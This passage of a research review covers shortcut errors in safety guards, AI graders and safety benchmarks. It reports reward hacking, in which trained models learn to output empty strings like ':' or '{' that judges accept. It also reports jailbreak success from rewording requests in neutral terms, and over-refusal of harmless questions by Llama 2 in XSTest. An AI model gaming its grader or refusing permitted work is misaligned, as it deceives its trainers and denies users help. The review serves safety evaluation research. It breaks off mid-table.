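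WildGuard's failure rate fell most, from 37.7% to 2.9% on the first test. The GuardReasoner models kept the highest rates, at 11.7% for the 1B model and 8.5% for the 8B. The search placed phrases only at the start of responses and used no BeaverTails data, so the improvement carried over to new positions and new data. It may not carry over to new wording, because the tests after the repair used the same three phrases as the search.

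The guards largely kept their ability to recognise real refusals. For the five that label refusals, average F1 on refusals fell from 87.1% to 86.6%, and the share of refusals recognised fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. Average F1 for harmful responses on WildGuardTest barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%.

F1 stayed stable even though the guards wrongly rejected more harmless responses after the repair. Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so precision must have fallen for F1 to stay level. The published scores imply that the seven guards wrongly rejected an average of 52 of the test's 1,406 harmless responses before the repair and 81 after it. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the implied number rose from 79 to 168.

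This complicates the explanation of the repair, because if a guard has become more likely to call any response harmful, added text is also less likely to change its verdict to safe. After the repair, both Llama Guard 3 models failed on only 0.35% of responses that followed a refusal, far below the 4% to 5% they failed on after neutral sentences before the repair. It would have been useful to test the original guard with a lower threshold for comparison. A general shift is less likely to explain WildGuard's result, since its wrongful rejections rose only from 29 to 47 while its failures almost disappeared.

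Switching off only attention heads left WildGuard with a failure rate of 16.0%. Switching off only neurons reduced the rate to zero, but the guard then caught 30% of harmful responses, down from 67%. The experiment supports the claim that the selected components contribute to the failures, and that a guard can lose much of the shortcut while still recognising refusals. It does not show how the guard acquired the shortcut.

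### When the prompt changes the verdict on the response

A guard can also judge a response by the prompt that came before it. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this using a safety benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They had Llama Guard 3 8B classify each response once with the prompt visible and once without it.

Harmful prompts made the guard more likely to call the response harmful, whether or not it was. When a harmful prompt received a safe response, the guard flagged both in 4% of cases with the prompt visible and in 1% without it. Tasawong and colleagues call this shortcut reasoning, since the guard appears to treat a harmful prompt as evidence that the response is harmful.

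That inference is a poor one for a chatbot that usually refuses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, a 2026 study of 41,944 exchanges with seven models, found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Guards trained for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) to predict harmful exchanges reached an AUPRC of up to 0.885 when they saw the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 from the prompt alone. (AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, with 1 as a perfect score.)

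Hiding the prompt nevertheless made Llama Guard 3 miss more harmful responses. When both prompt and response were harmful, the share of cases in which it flagged the prompt but passed the response rose from 16% to 26%. The benchmark's general section has 1,992 harmful responses to harmful prompts and 800 safe responses. With that mix, hiding the prompt would prevent 24 wrongful rejections but add about 199 wrongful acceptances.

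Some of this loss is expected, because the prompt can affect whether a response is harmful. "Yes, twice that amount is fine" may be good advice about watering a plant and dangerous advice about a medicine. Tasawong and colleagues argue that the harm in their benchmark is usually evident from the response itself, which would make the prompt less necessary there. But some responses may still depend on the question for their meaning, and the published rates do not separate those from responses that the guard should have caught without the prompt.

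The guard misclassified over 99% of exchanges with a safe prompt and a harmful response. The safe prompts probably did not cause these errors, because hiding them made little difference. Many of the responses may also not have been clearly harmful. The benchmark labels content "sensitive" if annotators found it ambiguous or could not agree on it, and its scoring counts sensitive responses as harmful. If the 99% covers the benchmark's cultural section as well as the general one, the published counts imply that 834 of the 866 responses were sensitive and only 32 were clearly harmful.

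A developer could keep the prompt in the guard's input and train the guard on all four combinations of safe and harmful prompts and responses, including harmful responses that contain a refusal. Neither the prompt's label nor an apology would then be enough to predict whether the response is harmful. Hiding the prompt would not stop the guard from treating an apology as a sign of safety, because the apology is in the response.

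## AI graders that accept a colon as a correct answer

When a language model grades the answers of a model in training, the grader is meant to protect the correctness of those answers. Developers use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model in training more likely to give the rewarded answers.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that assess one response from judges that compare two or rank several. The judges in this section assess one response at a time by checking it against a reference answer. This task looks easy because the judge doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

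An ordinary program can make the same comparison, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, it may reject "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs for checking mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers. When a small language model reviewed the answers that one program rejected during training, the average score of the model being trained rose from 55.0 to 57.3 on mathematics tests.

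A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards within that group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage depends only on the judge's verdicts, so a wrongly accepted answer gets the same boost as a correct one.

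### The run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues found the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave it 5,000 new questions, and 94.26% of its answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". Nearly all the others were similar opening lines, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge rated about 90% of these answers correct.

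To see whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten answers with no content. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five benchmarks. Two benchmarks cover general subjects, and three cover mathematics at primary-school (GSM8K), high-school (MATH) and competition level (AIME). The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers as correct, averaged over the ten.

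| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

On the first benchmark, o1 and Claude 4 accepted very few empty answers, but o1 accepted 17.6% of them on GSM8K, and Claude 4 accepted more than a quarter on MATH and AIME. Claude 4 accepted a lone colon on 1.0% of the multi-subject questions and on 53.6% of the MATH questions. A developer who tested a judge on one subject could therefore be badly wrong about its safety on another.

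Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the flaw either. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that uses human-checked labels, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time and Claude 4 95.0%. The prompt had no obvious fault, since it included an instruction for these judges to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

### Larger judges, longer reasoning and hidden questions

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts agreed little with those of human graders. Wrongful acceptances rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

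Zhao and colleagues also tried two changes that need no retraining. In the first, the judge reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. In the second, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. The table shows how often, on average, the judge wrongly accepted the ten empty answers.

| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and vote | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and vote | 7B, no question |
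|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge on general subjects but made the smaller one worse on every benchmark. Removing the question worked much better, especially in mathematics. This method is less suitable for open-ended subjects, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

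Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of the submitted answer. They suggest that other large judges may do the same. Such a judge would accept almost any submission whenever its own solution was right. It could not do this without seeing the question, which may explain why withholding the question helped.

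The wording of an empty answer also affected the judge's verdict. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the English word "Solution" 90.9% of the time and its Japanese equivalent 12.9% of the time. A judge that ignored the submitted answer would treat all ten empty answers alike, so ignoring the answer cannot be the whole explanation.

### Twenty thousand truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues fixed this by training judges on examples of empty answers. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and sampled 20,000 of its questions. They had GPT-4o-mini solve these step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. In a typical first sentence, the model describes what the problem requires without working anything out. They checked that none of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

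The 7B version wrongly accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average across the five benchmarks, and the highest rate for any one of them on a single benchmark was 2.9%. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it did not achieve this by rejecting more answers of every kind.

The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge was trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, and its wrongful acceptance rate averaged 1.1%. The base model averaged 12.6%, though it also used a different prompt. The extra examples helped most on NaturalReasoning, where they reduced the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

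Zhao and colleagues did not use the repaired judges to train another model, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. The survey describes a similar repair that researchers did test during training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on short strings it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

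### Errors that training can find

Not every error in a judge ruins the model it trains. If errors strike at random, they weaken the learning signal by a factor of

J = 1 − wrongful acceptance rate − wrongful rejection rate

As long as J is positive, correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. The trained model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

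Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with an exact checker, then altered it to accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to the start of its answers and mostly kept calculating properly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, so the initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

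Huang and colleagues observed a similar failure without planting a flaw. After they fine-tuned a small judge, it recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. About 450 iterations into training a model with this judge, the model's rewards surged while GPT-4o's grades for it fell steeply. The model had started to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The original judge was less accurate but was not exploited in this way.

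A third judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted almost none of their empty or deceptive answers, and that its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout training. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, since it also accepts some empty answers.

The problem also occurs outside question answering. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated environments, reports that an agent training on search tasks learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into its outputs. The judge then accepted results it should have rejected. Adding a general style check stopped this in later runs.

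### Exposure

These cases leave a practical question open. A judge may wrongly accept a dozen kinds of empty answer, and a developer would like to know which of them a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the judge alone cannot settle this, because training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. Multiplying by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses:

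rewarded responses per step = N × p × a

N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting model's responses that consist of the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues used 32 questions with eight responses each, so N is 256. A pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns

256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6.1 rewards per step.

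A pattern with rates of 0.3% and 90% earns

256 × 0.003 × 0.90 ≈ 0.7 rewards per step.

The first pattern should become established sooner because it receives about nine times as many rewards, although someone auditing only the judge would rank the second as the worse flaw.

### The 36 training runs

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues' tests and one from Zhao and colleagues'. They include lone symbols, gibberish, opening lines and bare claims that the answer is correct. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted one fixed example of each pattern on 471 mathematics problems. (For gibberish, they used a new random string each time.)

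Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which almost never produces these patterns by itself. They therefore first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the model, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. A judge's acceptance rates stayed the same across the three versions, so the experiment could separate the effect of how often the model produced the patterns from the effect of the judge's flaws.

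The researchers then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with the judge as the only source of reward. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three versions of the model. Another nine used three other judges, and the last three were controls with no patterns added. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

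A model exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table compares four ways of predicting the outcome. The AUC measures how well each one ranks exploited patterns above unexploited ones, and it covers the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern named correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
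| Model's production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. The top two AUC values are close, probably because a judge rejects many of the patterns almost every time, so its acceptance rate alone rules them out. Exposure adds the most when a judge has several serious flaws.

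Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin: the step number was roughly 280 divided by the number of rewarded responses per step. By the paper's fitted formula, exploitation of the pattern with 6.1 rewards per step in the example above would begin at about step 43. The pattern with 0.7 would need about 410 steps, which is longer than these runs lasted. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step was exploited in the 36 runs.

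### Why the judge's accuracy did not help

An AUC of 0.379 is worse than guessing, which means the more accurate judges were exploited somewhat more often. With only four judges, this does not show that accuracy is harmful. But accuracy is a single figure for the whole judge, so it could not have identified which pattern a model would exploit.

Accuracy also measures performance on the wrong kind of answer. Lyu and colleagues measured it on 1,000 of the model's own responses, half of them correct and half wrong. Before the patterns were added, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so a test of 1,000 ordinary responses would usually contain no empty answers. The fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' experiment was 97.9% accurate and xVerify was 98.5% accurate, but on hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and xVerify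 in none.

The experiment also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge failed when the original did not. Huang and colleagues had guessed that their trained models were too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The original was exploited in only one of its three runs on hard problems, the one in which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. Its lower acceptance rate may therefore have been enough to protect it in the earlier study.

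### Hard problems make an empty answer worth more

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The original model had solved these once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for the easy problems. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, seven had exploitation in the run on hard problems, and the other five had none.

GRPO's formula offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

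√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

An accepted response has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of the eight accepted, and 0.54 when six are accepted. Early in training, the exploited judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

For training to reinforce a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the model's other responses. If a judge accepts 65% of ordinary responses to easy problems and 60% of the empty ones, training makes the empty ones less likely on average. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern minus its average acceptance rate, which raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty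 may not explain all of the difference between them.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. Four of these repeated earlier runs but used a fixed rule to block one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four, while those based on the judge's acceptance rate were wrong in all four. In the two runs that blocked the previously successful pattern, the model exploited a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

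The other six runs used two added patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the acceptance rate or the production rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. The table shows the first run for each pair, with exposure given as rewarded responses per step.

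| Exploited first | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Other pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 |
| Claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 |

Exposure did not predict whether the winning pattern would last. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern later replaced it. When nearly all responses in a group contain the winning pattern, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate. A pattern that the judge accepts more often then has an advantage, if the model still produces it occasionally. In the run with "{", the model exploited that symbol by step 40 and "Thought process:" by step 50. If a developer blocks only the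 flaw with the highest exposure, the model may therefore soon exploit another.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments used one small model, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns researchers already knew. In the main runs, the added patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Without the added patterns, exploitation was not feasible at this scale. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 naturally occurring patterns, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards per step, and none of the three control runs showed any exploitation.

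Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained 7B models that adopted empty answers nobody had planted. Huang and colleagues' run lasted more than 300 steps. The exposure experiments do not show how a pattern becomes common enough to exploit in such a run. Measuring the starting model could miss a pattern that becomes common only later in training.

The newest judges in the study differed sharply. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted "{" as a correct answer on 84.7% of the 471 problems, but accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% and almost none of the other patterns. Its prompt left out the question and told it to reject nonsensical answers, so hiding the question does not reliably prevent these errors. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model with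 Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, because even a model that produced those two patterns at the highest rate they had measured would have received fewer than 0.17 rewards per step.

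## Safety test sets that rely on alarming words

Developers use safety benchmarks to decide whether a model or guardrail is safe enough, and a benchmark can depend on surface features just as a guardrail can. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe its two parts: a list of requests that a model should refuse, and a rule for scoring the replies. The tester sends each request to the model, scores the reply and reports the attack success rate:

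attack success rate = requests that received a harmful reply / all requests

A low failure rate on a safety test should mean that the model does not help people do harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that developers cite such results when they release models, and that auditors and regulators increasingly rely on them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure.

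Both the requests and the scoring rule can make a safety test misleading. If every request contains alarming words, a low rate of harmful responses may show only that the model refuses requests containing those words. A scoring rule that looks for apologies measures how often the model apologises.

### Wording and repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used lists. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and consists of harmful requests written as instructions. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed to make results comparable across studies, and its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models.

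Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, listed the most frequent words and short phrases in the two sets. Many make a harmful purpose explicit, such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write like this. That is plausible, but they did not compare the wording with a collection of real attacks. They also used only HarmBench's 200 standard requests. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench has a separate category that places the harmful aim in a realistic story or personal situation, so the criticism may not apply to that category.

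To find near-duplicates, Golchin and Wetter used an embedding model to compare every pair of requests:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two requests' lists of numbers, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had at least one near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, and 16% of its requests had near-duplicates at 0.85.

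Some of this similarity comes from shared sentence openings, but AdvBench also repeats its subjects. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so a model that refuses this one kind of request passes 24 times. Repetition also makes the results less precise than they appear. When Golchin and Wetter grouped requests with a similarity above 0.9 and kept one from each group, 207 of the 520 remained. If the removed requests add no information, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 6.8 percentage points instead of 4.3.

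### The same aims in neutral words

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the alarming language while keeping each request's aim. They sent both versions to ten models, and GPT-5.1 judged the replies. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
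| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
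| Average | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

The original scores did not predict which models would do better on the rewritten requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rates on the original HarmBench requests and the highest on the rewritten ones. The results cover these models with little or no extended reasoning. Golchin and Wetter set it to low for Gemini 3 Pro, turned it off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a version of Grok 4 without it.

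They found the same pattern on 288 requests from StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' benchmark. The average rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. (Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 in this test.) Researchers still use these sets, sometimes claiming less about what the sets test. *Self-ReSET* (2026), for instance, uses StrongREJECT and HarmBench to test defenses against prompts "containing clearly malicious keywords".

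### Whether the words caused the refusals

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse the original requests largely because of the alarming words. That conclusion holds only if the rewritten requests kept their original aims. As a safeguard, they gave the judge a description of each original aim and told it to rate a reply as safer if the reply no longer served that aim. But the same model rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so it could have made the same misreading both times.

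Three experts also rated 100 of the replies, but not the rewritten requests. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on safety 90% of the time, but a judge that couldn't tell safe replies from unsafe ones could score almost as high. If the experts considered 88% of the replies unsafe, roughly the share that the judge found on AdvBench, a judge that called every reply unsafe would agree with them 88% of the time.

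Even so, judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If half of the successes on the rewritten AdvBench requests were misjudged, the rate would still be 44%, more than eleven times the original. The exact figures are uncertain, but the original test sets clearly made these models look safer than they were.

The words alone may not have been responsible, because the rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world. Models should answer harmless questions about games and novels, so a model may have answered because it took the request for fiction. A fictional setting also makes harm harder to judge, since a plan for an imaginary world helps an attacker only if it works in the real one. The judge therefore also rated whether each reply was practical in reality, but this barely changed the results. On AdvBench, it rated 88.2% of replies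 unsafe and 87.5% both unsafe and practical. Human experts agreed less often on practicality, with pairs giving the same verdict 77% of the time.

To separate the two effects, a test would need requests that use neutral words but keep the original setting. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes a related control that rephrases harmful requests and forbids fictional framing, but it also forbids softening the request, so it tests only the effect of rephrasing. Karne's experiment suggests that wording has a large effect of its own, because Gemma 4 answered far more of the same harmful requests when they were worded indirectly than when they were blunt.

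Alarming words are also legitimate evidence of intent. Someone who asks how to do something "without getting caught" reveals something about their purpose, and a human reader would also find the request harder to recognise as harmful without that phrase. The increase therefore shows that models often miss a disguised purpose, but not that they ignore a visible one. To test whether models react to the words themselves, a test set needs harmless requests that contain them.

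### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, some ask for a definition or a historical fact, and others concern sport or video games. The test set also includes 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The two versions form a minimal pair, in which the alarming word stays the same but the harmfulness changes.

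Röttger and colleagues read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, which combine refusing with answering.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused | Harmful, partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original safety instructions | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
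| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

Llama 2 with its original instructions would rank slightly above GPT-4 on a test with only the harmful questions. But it also fully or partly refused almost 60% of the harmless questions. It fully refused 24 of the 25 about safe contexts such as games, including one about killing an opponent in Call of Duty.

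Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts too strongly to particular words. They suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests during Llama 2's safety training, but Meta has not published the data that would confirm this.

XSTest counts refusing a harmless question about a game as an error. Yet Röttger and colleagues accept that developers may want to refuse some requests with fictional settings, such as how to stage a massacre for a television show, because users could otherwise get harmful help by placing a request in a game or novel. The success of Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests suggests this concern was justified. A model that refused everything set in fiction would do better on those requests but worse on XSTest.

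XSTest is more useful for finding faults in a model than for ruling them out. Its questions are single English sentences, and Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model performs well in general.

### Guard models on public and new prompts

Guard models can also do well on prompts with familiar wording but badly on others. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a request as ordinary business or research. The table shows the share of prompts each guard classified correctly, for the nine guards with separate results.

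| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

For some guards, the comparison exaggerates the drop. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, while all but ten of the new prompts were labelled harmful. A guard that passes almost everything will therefore score much better on the public set. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so the different mixtures explain most or all of its drop. Qwen3Guard's decline remains, from about 90%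 of the harmful public prompts to roughly a third of the new ones. (These are estimates, because the study's own prompt counts do not fully agree.)

Young suggests that guards may have seen the public prompts in training or adapted too closely to their style, but says the results cannot prove that guards had seen them. The new prompts were both unfamiliar and less openly harmful, and either difference could have caused the errors. Testing guards on new prompts in blunt language would help distinguish between these two causes.

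Young also wrote the new prompts and reports a margin of error of 8.2 points for them. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for sampling error to explain, but questionable labels might account for part of it. One published example of the new prompts is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). This question seems harmless, so a guard that passes it may be right.

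### Scoring replies by their apologies

A benchmark with well-chosen requests can still mislead if it scores the replies badly. Many early studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They counted a reply with a listed phrase as a refusal and any other reply as a successful attack.

Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases counts some harmful replies as safe, because a model can apologise and then comply. In the XSTest experiment, Mistral with safety instructions gave 200 replies to harmful questions, and 18 were partial refusals. A phrase list cannot separate these from full refusals, and guard models can make the same mistake when they treat an apology as a sign of safety. A phrase list can also mistake sympathy for refusal. GPT-4 answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster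 with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and Röttger and colleagues found that their phrase matcher counted this as a refusal.

The opposite error is to count a reply as harmful because it lacks a listed phrase. The model may have refused in other words. Röttger and colleagues' matcher found refusals in 67% of the guarded Mistral model's replies to harmful questions, while human readers found full or partial refusals in 96.5%. The reply may also be useless to an attacker. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared scoring rules on 50 AdvBench requests and three small open models. For attacks that translated the requests into less common languages, phrase matching counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from one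 of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

### How StrongREJECT scores a reply

StrongREJECT measures how much a reply would help the person who asked. Its 313 requests have answers that a person can check, and a language model grades each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to a 0 to 1 scale. A reply that does not refuse and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5. Incoherent text with the lowest ratings scores 0, the same as a refusal.

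Souly and colleagues checked this against five people's ratings of 1,361 replies to requests modified by 17 jailbreak methods. The table compares several graders with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Grader | Average overestimate of harm | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
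|---|---|---|---|
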